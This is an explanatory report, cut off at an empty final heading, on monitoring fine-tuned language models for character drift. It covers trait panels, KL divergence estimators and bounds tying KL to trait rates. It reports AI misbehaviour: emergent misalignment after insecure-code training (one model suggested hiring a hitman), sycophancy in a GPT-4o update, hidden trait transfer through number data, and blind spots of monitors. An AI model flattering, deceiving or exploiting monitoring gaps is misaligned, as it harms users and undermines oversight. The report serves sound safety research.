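# Overall drift measures as a backstop for fixed trait panels in fine-tuned language models

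## What a fixed trait panel can miss, and what an overall drift measure is for

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital supplier, for example, might train a general chat model on medical questions. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Because all answers depend on the same weights, an adjustment made for one task can change behaviour on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists ordinary situations in which this can happen: providers update models without changing their names, businesses specialise them, and training pipelines train models on their own filtered outputs.

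Developers test a model again after fine-tuning, and some of those tests measure character traits, such as how readily the model flatters, deceives, or helps with something dangerous. A trait panel is a fixed set of these tests, each of which scores one trait before and after fine-tuning. A trait that isn't on the panel can change without affecting any of the scores. An overall drift measure is a single number for how far the model has moved from where it started, calculated without reference to any particular trait. Developers can run it alongside a trait panel as a backstop, a second check meant to catch changes the panel doesn't test for.

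### Two meanings of "base model"

In this report, both kinds of check compare a model against the starting model, which is the model as it was just before the fine-tuning under test. Many papers call this the "base model", but that phrase also has an older, narrower meaning. It refers to a model that has only been pretrained, or trained to predict text from a very large corpus, and has not yet had the further training that turns it into a chat assistant. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use only the narrower meaning in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, whereas Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, apply the phrase to finished chat models that they are about to fine-tune.

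The choice of baseline matters for any measure of distance. If someone wants to know how last week's fine-tuning changed a chat model but measures drift from the pretrained model, the result also includes every change the developer made to turn it into a chat model. A small recent change could easily go unnoticed among those.

### How a panel works, and where it stops

A recent benchmark called EMERGE is a good specimen of a trait panel. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, test eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They use 3,202 test items, roughly 400 per behaviour. Two other language models act as judges and grade each answer against a rubric written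 for that behaviour. The result is a rate, the share of usable answers that show the behaviour, and the panel reports how far fine-tuning has pushed the rate up as a fraction of the room it had left to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change and a shift of 1 means the worst possible rate. If a model deceived on 60% of the deception items before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.31 means it deceives on about 72% of them afterwards.

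Every part of this procedure is specific to a named behaviour. The prompts are written to elicit that behaviour, the rubric describes it, and the judges grade only that. A model that has become contemptuous of its users' religion, for example, will score differently only if the contempt affects one of the eight measured behaviours. Domingues and colleagues state that these behaviours are not meant to cover every form of misalignment, and they built the benchmark so that others can add more.

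Results from Domingues and colleagues show how much a narrower test can miss. Much of the earlier research relied on eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and reported a single rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues put the same questions to eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen different datasets. For two of the datasets, the average rate was 0.00. These zeros were misleading, because on the eight-behaviour panel the models trained on one of the datasets (insecure code) had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, and those trained on the other (misaligned maths answers) by 0.31 on deception. The exact sizes deserve some caution, since the figures come from one training run per model and dataset, and the deception items had high failure rates even before fine-tuning.

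A panel can also miss a change in a trait it lists, because it tests that trait only under particular conditions. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason at length before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful. He then tested whether it would decline chances to expand its own resources and access. With reasoning switched on, which is the default, it gave the aligned answer about 1 percentage point less often than a version trained only on correct advice, a gap well within the noise, but with reasoning switched off, the gap was 30 points.

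A developer should add traits to the panel and vary the test conditions. But someone first has to think of each new trait, and each new test needs prompts, a rubric and a judge that someone has checked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of this kind of failure is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the withdrawn model "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

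OpenAI's pre-release checks included automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in a trial and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model.

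None of the tests used in the release decision measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had been researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The likely cause was also hard to predict from the list of changes. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user trial had a related flaw, since people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them.

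Some of the expert testers did report that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking of tone and style and did not name sycophancy. A backstop should give roughly this kind of signal, showing that something has changed without identifying what. OpenAI weighed these reports against the good scores and released the model anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. After the public had found the problem, OpenAI added the missing sycophancy tests to its release process.

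Outsiders cannot tell whether an overall drift measure would have been a better warning than the testers' unease, because OpenAI's two accounts include no drift figure for the update. There is some reason to doubt it, since the company had set out to adjust the model's default personality. A deliberate change like that should produce drift of its own, so a high reading might not have surprised anyone.

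A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a sillier case, in which the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Nobody would have put this habit on a trait panel in advance, and no failing test revealed it. It was found after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for a count. The source was a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but the habit spread to answers outside it.

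### Changes far from the training topic

The training data is not enough to determine which traits to test, mainly because of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. Testing a medical fine-tune only for bad medical advice, or a coding fine-tune only for bad code, could miss this broader behaviour.

In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the user requests a function that copies a file, and the answer also sets the file's permissions, without being asked, so that every user of the machine can read, change and run it. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original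 GPT-4o gave none. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a fine-tuned model suggested hiring a hitman.

In their controls, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The topic of the training data is therefore a poor guide to which traits will change. The insecure-code models also usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a panel made up mostly of refusal tests, a common kind of safety test, could have missed the problem.

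Reading the data more closely may not help either. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated only sequences of numbers. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number with negative associations, such as 666 or 187 (the California penal code section for murder), and found that training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. A reviewer of that dataset would see only numbers and have no reason to add a trait to the panel.

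The effect does not appear in every model. Under one training recipe, the average shift on the eight-behaviour panel of Domingues and colleagues ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A developer cannot easily predict the shift from the training data alone, which is the case for measuring the model as a whole.

### What a drift measure has to establish

Overall drift measures fall into three families:

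- Output measures, chiefly KL divergence, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same text.
- Representation measures compare the internal activations, the intermediate numbers each model computes while processing the same prompts.
- Weight measures compare the stored parameters directly, and need no prompts at all.

A developer can compute an overall drift measure without deciding beforehand what might have gone wrong, but the resulting number still has to be interpreted. To use the measure as a backstop, the developer needs to know whether a large value means that the model's character changed and whether a small value means that it did not.

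A large overall drift does not necessarily mean that a model has become harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless material also changes a model, sometimes a lot, as Nghiem and colleagues found when they trained the same models on safe and dangerous answers to identical prompts. A serious change may also add very little to the overall measure if it appears on only a few kinds of prompt, because the measure is an average over all of them.

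Researchers use three statistics to grade a measure on these two questions. To illustrate them, suppose a team has ten fine-tuned models and knows from exhaustive testing that the character of four of them has changed. The team computes a drift value for each model, in arbitrary units.

| Model | Drift value | Character changed? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | yes |
| B | 9 | no |
| C | 8 | yes |
| D | 7 | yes |
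| E | 6 | no |
| F | 5 | no |
| G | 4 | no |
| H | 3 | yes |
| I | 2 | no |
| J | 1 | no |

The team decides to raise an alarm at any value of 7 or more, which flags A, B, C and D. The miss rate is the share of changed models that the alarm fails to flag. It misses only H out of four changed models, so the miss rate is 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged models that the alarm flags. It flags only B out of six unchanged models, so the false-alarm rate is about 17%. Nghiem and colleagues call these the false negative rate and the false positive rate. B might be a model that trained for a long time on harmless arithmetic, and H one that became sycophantic only when users ask about their investments.

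The false-alarm rate and the miss rate both depend on where the team sets the threshold. At a threshold of 3, the alarm catches all four changed models but also flags four of the six unchanged ones, a false-alarm rate of 67%. At 10, it raises no false alarms but misses three of the four changed models, a miss rate of 75%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the quality of the ranking without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen changed model has a higher drift value than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Four changed and six unchanged models make 24 pairs. A outranks all six unchanged models, C and D outrank five each, and H outranks two, which gives 18 pairs out of 24 and an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A drift measure with a respectable AUROC can still rank a changed model below most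 unchanged ones. In this example, any threshold low enough to catch H also flags four of the six unchanged models.

A further difficulty in real experiments is that researchers can fill in the table's last column only by running behavioural tests. Nghiem and colleagues, for example, count a model as dangerous when more than 6% of its scored answers are misaligned. Such labels have limited resolution. When Kaplan put the same questions twice to the same unaltered model, the two scores for self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so "unchanged" can only mean that any change was too small for the test to detect. The labels also cover only the traits that somebody tested. A published miss rate therefore applies to known traits, and extending it to the unlisted ones, for which a developer wants a backstop, assumes that they leave similar traces.

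## Measuring KL divergence from the starting model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence expresses the size of that change as a number, and it is the usual measure of drift in a model's outputs.

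### A single next token

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three words, and a user has just asked whether her business plan is any good. The table gives each model's probabilities for the first word of the reply.

| First word | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio: ln(fine-tuned / starting) | Log-ratio × fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.182 | −0.091 |
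| No | 0.39 | 0.30 | −0.262 | −0.079 |
| Brilliant | 0.01 | 0.20 | 2.996 | 0.599 |

The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, 0.43. In general, for a first model P and a second model Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

The total is zero if the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise, with no upper limit. Single terms can be negative, as two of them are here. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the gap here is 0.43 nats, or 0.62 bits.

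KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. With the starting model first, the weights are its probabilities, and the result for the same table is only 0.18 nats. The difference comes from "brilliant", which has a weight of 0.20 when the fine-tuned model is first and 0.01 when the starting model is first.

According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) is generally large when the fine-tuned model often produces text that was unlikely under the starting model, and KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) is large when text that was likely under the starting model has become unlikely. If the fine-tuned model had instead almost stopped producing "No", with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for the three words, KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) would be 1.13 nats and KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) would be 0.44. KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) therefore suits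 finding new habits, such as flattery, while KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) suits finding lost ones, such as a warning the model no longer gives.

Papers on reinforcement learning usually call KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) the "reverse" KL. But "forward" and "reverse" depend on which model the writer treats as the target, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the label.

### From one token to a whole answer

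The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The log-ratio for the answer is therefore the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. This gives the chain rule for KL, by which the divergence between two models' answers to a prompt equals the sum of their next-token divergences along an answer, averaged over answers sampled from the first model.

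That average covers every answer the model could give, and there are infinitely many. Nobody can compute it exactly for neural language models, so researchers estimate it from a sample of answers and then average over a set of prompts (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*).

Per-response KL is the sum of the divergence over all the tokens in an answer, and per-token KL is the average over single tokens. If two models differ by 0.05 nats at a typical token, a 200-token answer has a per-response KL of about 10 nats, so a reader who confuses the two measures will be wrong by a factor of 200. Fine-tuning that makes answers twice as long will also roughly double the per-response KL, even if the change at each token stays the same. Per-token KL avoids this problem, but it depends on how the developer averages. Pooling the tokens of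 all answers gives long answers more weight than averaging within each answer first.

### The procedure

Lambert gives short code for the calculation, taken from a kind of training that penalises drift. Adapted to a comparison of two finished models, it has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and format them identically for both models, including any system prompt.
2. Obtain an answer to each prompt, usually by sampling one from the fine-tuned model.
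3. Run both models once over the same text, prompt and answer together. Neither model writes anything at this stage. Each produces its probabilities for every position.
4. At each token of the answer, look up the log-probability that each model gave to the token actually there, and subtract the starting model's from the fine-tuned model's.
5. Add up the differences within each answer for the per-response figure, or divide by the number of tokens for the per-token figure, and average over the prompts.

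The sampling settings in step 2 have to match the probabilities in step 3. Many systems sample at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or discard improbable tokens. These answers don't come from the model's original distribution, so the average of their log-ratios is no longer the KL divergence between the two models. The simplest fix is to sample at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens.

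### Whose answers to score

The procedure estimates KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) when the answers come from the fine-tuned model. To estimate KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) instead, the developer uses answers from the starting model and reverses the subtraction in step 4.

The choice of which model's answers to score also determines which behaviour the calculation covers. If a fine-tuned model has begun to flatter its users, its own answers contain the flattery, and the starting model will give those passages a low probability. The starting model's answers contain hardly any flattery. Scoring them shows that the fine-tuned model has become less likely to write a sober reply, but misses the paragraphs of praise it would have written after opening with "Brilliant". To catch unexpected new habits, a developer should therefore score the fine-tuned model's answers first, then score the starting model's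 answers separately to catch lost habits. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also choose the trained model's answers first in *Sparse but Critical*, a study of reinforcement learning, because this shows how far the starting model would have to adapt to imitate the trained one.

A third option is fixed text that neither model generated, such as web pages or a published set of answers. This is convenient for comparing many models, since each needs only one pass over the same documents. But the plain average of the log-ratios on such text shows which model predicts the documents better, and is not a KL divergence in either direction. The documents may also contain nothing that either model would generate for a user.

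### Which prompts to use

Average KL divergence reflects only the prompts used to measure it. If a model is fine-tuned for medicine, medical questions will mostly capture the change the developer intended. The emergent misalignment experiments are a reason to include prompts on subjects far from the training data and to report those results separately. Kaplan's result with reasoning switched on and off is a reason to run the same prompts in every mode users can select.

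Prompt wording also affects measured drift. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) measures how the probabilities of a fixed set of answers change after adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, repeating the whole prompt, or doing both. Across 552 models, each edit shifted the probabilities systematically, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects. If a developer changes the prompt template between the two models, some of the measured drift will come from the template.

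Oyama and colleagues worked mainly with instruction-style prompts, and they leave open whether their results apply to code, other languages or longer conversations. Any drift figure measured on a short list of single questions may likewise not apply to those settings.

### Three ways to estimate the same quantity

Step 4 uses the plain log-ratio, which many papers call k1. It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples, but a single sample can be far off. In the three-word example, the true value is 0.43, while an answer contributes −0.18 if it starts with "Partly", −0.26 if it starts with "No" and 3.00 if it starts with "Brilliant". A small sample with few "Brilliant"s can even give a negative estimate, although KL divergence is never negative.

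The k3 form avoids negative values. With r as the starting model's probability for a token divided by the fine-tuned model's, it replaces the plain log-ratio, −ln r, with:

k3 = r − 1 − ln r

The extra term, r − 1, averages to zero over the fine-tuned model's own samples, so the expected value stays the same. The three words now contribute 0.02, 0.04 and 2.05, and the weighted average is again 0.43. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners often prefer k3 because its values vary less from sample to sample.

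The estimate can be badly wrong, though, when the fine-tuned model rarely produces an output that was common in the starting model. Suppose the probability of "No" falls from 0.39 to 0.001. Then r is 390, and each sample containing "No" adds about 383 to the total, but only one sample in a thousand contains it. Most runs of a few hundred samples will miss it and give too low a figure, and a run that includes it will give a figure that is much too high.

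The third method uses the probabilities of the whole vocabulary to compute the exact next-token KL at each position in a sampled answer, as in the table above, and then adds up these values. The sampled answer still determines the text that precedes each position, but the value at a position doesn't depend on which token was drawn there. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, never negative and at least as stable as the plain log-ratio. It adds little computing time because both models produce the full list of probabilities anyway.

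They tested the three methods on a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write favourable film reviews. They used 512 prompts, each the first few words of a review, and sampled 4,000 continuations per prompt. With one continuation per prompt, the plain log-ratio and the exact sum both gave a per-response KL of 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11. The k3 form gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The k3 form did worse because of negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the trained one wrote only rarely.

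The two papers apply the k3 formula differently, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the preference for k3 that Shah and colleagues describe. Shah and colleagues compute it for each token and add up the results, while Amini and colleagues compute it once for the whole answer, where r is the product of many ratios and can become enormous. The token-by-token version should be much less erratic, though the example with "No" shows that it can still be erratic at times. A developer who has the weights of both models can use the exact sum instead.

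The k3 form also requires text sampled from the fine-tuned model. *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for the PyTorch machine-learning library, states that on tokens from any other source the result estimates neither direction of KL. In the three-word example, applying the formula to words sampled from the starting model gives 0.05, whereas the two true values are 0.43 and 0.18. The developer would see no sign of the error, since the result is positive and plausibly small.

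### Sampling error

Sampling more continuations per prompt reduces the error. When Amini and colleagues went from one continuation per prompt to ten, the standard deviation of the plain log-ratio fell from 0.16 to 0.05, close to the factor of √10 that theory predicts. These figures include only the variation from sampling continuations, because the prompts stayed the same. A different set of 512 prompts would have given a somewhat different average.

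The choice of prompts often adds more uncertainty to a drift check than the sampling of answers does. A developer can estimate this uncertainty by computing one KL value per prompt and dividing the standard deviation of those values by the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation is 12 nats, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.6 nats. For the same amount of computing, new prompts usually add more information than further answers to the old ones. The formula becomes unreliable if a few prompts account for most of the total, so the individual values are worth checking as well as their average.

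### Jensen–Shannon divergence

KL becomes infinite if the first model gives some probability to a token and the second gives it none. That rarely happens with full probability lists, but it happens easily when software has cut off the unlikely tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

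The result doesn't depend on the order of the models and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In the three-word example it is 0.06. Meng and colleagues chose this measure for these properties and because a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the average.

The limit on Jensen–Shannon divergence makes it harder to tell extreme changes from milder ones. If the fine-tuned model gives a word a probability of 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.67 when the starting model gave that word one chance in a hundred, and 0.69 when it gave it one in a million. KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting) is 4.6 in the first case and 13.8 in the second, so it separates them far more clearly. This is useful for a backstop, where a model that has begun to say things its starting model would almost never have said is of particular interest.

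### What is possible through an API

The calculation so far assumes access to both models' weights. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has only an API, which accepts prompts and returns text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities.

If the API reports a log-probability for each token it returns, and the company has its own copy of the starting model, it can still compute the plain log-ratio. If the API returns only text, the company lacks the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities. It can still score the answers under its copy of the starting model, and *API-TAIL* (2026) uses this kind of scoring, with one answer per prompt, to detect whether a provider has substituted a different model. A low score can mean that the KL is large, but it can also mean that the model behind the API varies its wording more, which makes any particular answer less probable.

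Without a copy of the starting model, an outsider can compare the API's current behaviour with records of its past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to do this when log-probabilities are available. The method sends the same prompt many times, requests a single token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. If a token is missing from one of these lists, the method assigns it the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. It averages each token's log-probabilities separately for the past and current responses, then measures the gap between the two sets of averages. To test whether chance could explain the gap, it shuffles the responses between the two sets many times and counts how often a gap at least that large appears.

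*Model Equality Testing* (2024) needs only text. It collects completions from the API and from a reference model and tests statistically whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

Both tests give a yes-or-no result, and with enough samples they will detect a difference too small to matter. The difference may also not come from training. According to *API-TAIL*, controlled experiments have found that the software used to run a model can alter its outputs even when the weights and settings stay the same.

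### How large is a typical value?

A KL of 0.43 nats means little without something to compare it with. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest set of comparisons. It covers 66 pairs of models from the public repository Hugging Face, each made up of a fine-tuned model and its starting model, which is the "base" model named in the fine-tuned model's description. It reports KL in bits per byte of text so that models that divide text into tokens differently can be compared. A plain English letter takes up one byte.

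| Comparison | Median KL (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One model, 1,000 training steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model and its starting model | 0.40 |
| Before and after compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.44 |
| Before and after compression to 4-bit numbers | 0.49 |
| Random pair of the same model type, such as two Llama models | 0.95 |
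| Random pair of any type | 2.2 |

A fine-tuned model therefore tends to stay closer to its starting model than to other models of the same type. However, the divergences vary greatly. The mean for the 66 pairs is 1.5, almost four times the median, because a few pairs are extremely far apart.

Kishino and colleagues obtained these numbers using a different procedure from the one described above. They used 10,000 passages, averaging 972 bytes, from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other documents. For each pair of models, they computed the log-ratio on every passage and estimated KL as half the variance of the log-ratio across passages. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) introduced this shortcut, which makes it practical to compare a thousand models. The estimate is accurate when both models are close to the true source of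 the text, but Oyama and colleagues caution that it can fail otherwise.

Oyama and colleagues also tested a version of the shortcut for prompts and responses against the direct method of sampling answers. The rank correlation was 0.94 for eight models and 0.83 for twenty-four, which is good evidence that the shortcut puts pairs of models in roughly the right order. A rank correlation doesn't measure whether the values themselves are the right size, and they may well be too high. Suppose the passages come from the starting model, and the fine-tuned model is worse at computer code by 0.1 nats per token and unchanged on everything else. If half the passages are code and each has 240 tokens, the true KL(starting ‖ fine-tuned) is 12 nats per passage, but the shortcut's estimate, half the variance, is 72.

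The compression figures are another reason to doubt the estimate. Developers routinely store weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory and don't expect the model to change noticeably, yet the median estimate for compression is slightly larger than the one for fine-tuning. The two medians cover different sets of models, so the small gap between them means little. But an estimate that is about as large for routine compression as for fine-tuning can't be used to judge how much a model's character has changed.

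The choice of text also limits the comparison. When Kishino and colleagues drew another 10,000 passages from the Pile, the new estimates for one model's training checkpoints correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so which passages are drawn hardly matters. They did not test other kinds of text. The Pile consists of documents, whereas a developer checking a chat model cares about replies to users. At roughly four bytes per English token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token, but using that figure as a threshold for per-token KL on chat replies would be a mistake.

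### What an average over tokens hides

Two fine-tuned models can have the same average drift but differ from the starting model in different ways. Suppose each writes a 200-token answer. The first matches the starting model almost exactly at 196 tokens, with a KL of 0.001 at each, but differs sharply at the other four, with a KL of 1 at each. The second has a KL of 0.021 at every token. Both have a per-token KL of 0.021 and a per-response KL of 4.2, but the first may have changed its verdict on the business plan from "No" to "Brilliant", while the second may only have changed its phrasing slightly.

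Real training can produce the first pattern. Meng and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. They compared the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with different methods, SimpleRL and DAPO, on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students. In the answers the trained models wrote, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. The changes were largest on average near the beginning of an answer, where the model settles on an approach, and rose slightly again towards the end.

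To test whether the few large changes mattered, the researchers had the starting model write the answers but used the trained model's next token wherever the two models diverged strongly. With SimpleRL, about 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to more than 25%, matching the trained model. In the reverse experiment, putting about 29 of the starting model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the starting model's level. The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable in context. DAPO had improved the model much more, and reproducing its gains took about 280 substitutions.

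The pattern doesn't hold for fine-tuning in general. In a controlled comparison on the same starting model, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, changed a considerably larger share of the positions. The insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues were trained on example answers, so a harmful change may not always be confined to a few tokens. The experiments measured success at mathematics, so they do not show that a change in honesty or sycophancy would be as concentrated.

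Still, a developer who has computed the divergence at every token can report more than the mean without running the models again, such as the 99th percentile or the share of tokens above a fixed value. Meng and colleagues followed a smaller model through DAPO training and found that the 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. In a run like that, the change is much clearer in the top percentiles than at a typical token.

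## What a KL value implies about a trait

A per-response KL of 0.5 nats limits how much more often a fine-tuned model could flatter its users than the original model does. The same limit applies to every other trait on the tested prompts, including traits nobody has thought of testing. The limit is low enough to be useful when the KL is very small, but after most ordinary fine-tuning it is too high to rule anything out.

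### From whole answers to a single trait

Treat a trait as a yes-or-no property of an answer. Some fixed rule, such as a judge with a rubric, reads each answer and decides whether it flatters the user. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that show the trait, and p the share of the fine-tuned model's. These two rates have a KL divergence of their own, as if each model could only write "yes" or "no":

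kl(p ‖ q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, guarantees that kl(p ‖ q) cannot exceed the KL between the full answers. Sorting answers into two groups discards some of the evidence about which model wrote them and adds none.

The business-plan example shows this. If the trait is opening with "Brilliant", which rose from 1% to 20%, merging "Partly" and "No" into a single outcome gives a divergence of 0.4287 nats, against 0.4293 for the three separate words. The two values are close because the ratio of "Partly" to "No" barely changed. If the fine-tuned model had instead given "Partly" a probability of 0.10 and "No" 0.70, the full KL would be 0.83 nats, while the divergence for the trait alone would still be 0.43.

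Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, a paper on restoring safe behaviour in reasoning models, write out the general relation:

KL = kl(p ‖ q) + p × (KL among answers with the trait) + (1 − p) × (KL among answers without it)

Neither of the added terms can be negative, which proves the inequality. They capture all the drift that does not change the trait's rate, such as when the model flatters the same number of users in different words.

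The argument works for any trait, even if the rule for recognising it is written after the developer measures the KL. A small value limits how much sycophancy, deception or a fondness for goblins can increase. If a judge makes mistakes, the ceiling still applies to the rate it reports, provided the same judge grades both models.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) applies this reasoning to one trait, whether a model refuses a harmful request. It compares a model under a jailbreak attack with the same model given the plain request, and uses the divergence between the two to limit the gap in refusal rates.

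### The square-root bound

The formula for kl(p ‖ q) is awkward to solve for p. Pinsker's inequality replaces it with something simpler, and Lee and colleagues include a short proof. Hold q fixed and let p move away from it. At p = q the divergence is zero and its slope is zero. Its second derivative is 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is never below 4, because p(1 − p) is never above 1/4. A curve that starts flat at zero and bends upwards at least that sharply cannot fall below 2(p − q)². Therefore:

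2(p − q)² ≤ kl(p ‖ q) ≤ KL, and so |p − q| ≤ √(KL / 2)

The KL here is in nats per response. At 0.02 nats, the rate of any trait can have changed by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 points and so gives no information. In a 300-token response, 2 nats is only 0.0067 nats per token.

Lee and colleagues also prove that the same limit holds for any score between 0 and 1, not just for yes-or-no traits. If a judge grades sycophancy out of 100, a KL of 0.02 nats means the mean grade can change by at most 10 marks. They extend the result to sets of prompts, where the average KL limits the change in the average score. A developer can therefore put the usual per-response figure straight into the formula.

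The bound gets weaker as answers get longer, because per-response KL adds up over tokens. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) proves that if drift stays below a fixed size at every token, the bound grows with the square root of the answer's length. At 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 7 points for a 100-token answer and 14 points for a 400-token answer. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens reaches 2 nats, where the bound is 100 points and no longer rules out any change.

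For some traits, a developer can get a tighter limit. If the first 20 tokens show whether an answer has the trait, as they often do for a plain refusal, the developer can use the chain rule to add up the KL over those tokens and ignore the rest. At 0.001 nats per token, this gives 0.02 nats and a limit of 10 points, compared with 39 points for the full 300 tokens. Someone has to name the trait first, so this doesn't help with unlisted traits.

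### A looser version of the same bound

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a bound of this kind as a theorem about forgetting. TMS stands for Trajectory-Mixed Supervision, which fine-tunes a model partly on answers from its own earlier checkpoints. For any score between 0 and 1 on a fixed distribution of evaluation prompts, the average score can change by at most the average of √(2 × KL) over those prompts, where the fine-tuned model is the first argument of the KL.

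The limit in Khan and colleagues' theorem is twice the one from Pinsker's inequality. At 0.02 nats it allows a change of 20 points instead of 10, and it reaches 100 points, where it no longer rules anything out, at 0.5 nats instead of 2. The difference arises because the proof adds up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities over all answers. Any probability the fine-tuned model adds to some answers must come from others, so this sum counts every shift twice. The score can rise by no more than the probability moved, which is half the sum. The theorem is correct, but a developer can halve its limit.

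The theorem takes the square root of each prompt's KL before averaging, which can give a tighter limit than taking the square root of the average KL. If half the prompts have a KL of 0.04 nats and the other half have a KL of zero, the first method gives a limit of 7 points and the second gives 10, with the constant corrected. The first method needs accurate values for each prompt, however, because random error in non-negative per-prompt estimates makes the average of their square roots too low. The limit then looks stricter than it is.

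Khan and colleagues offer the theorem as a reason to expect that KL from the starting model will predict forgetting. The theorem requires the KL and the score to come from the same prompts. They describe comparing KL on prompts from the new task with losses on other benchmarks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a relationship between the two, and evidence for one has to come from the experiments.

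### Larger drift and rarer traits

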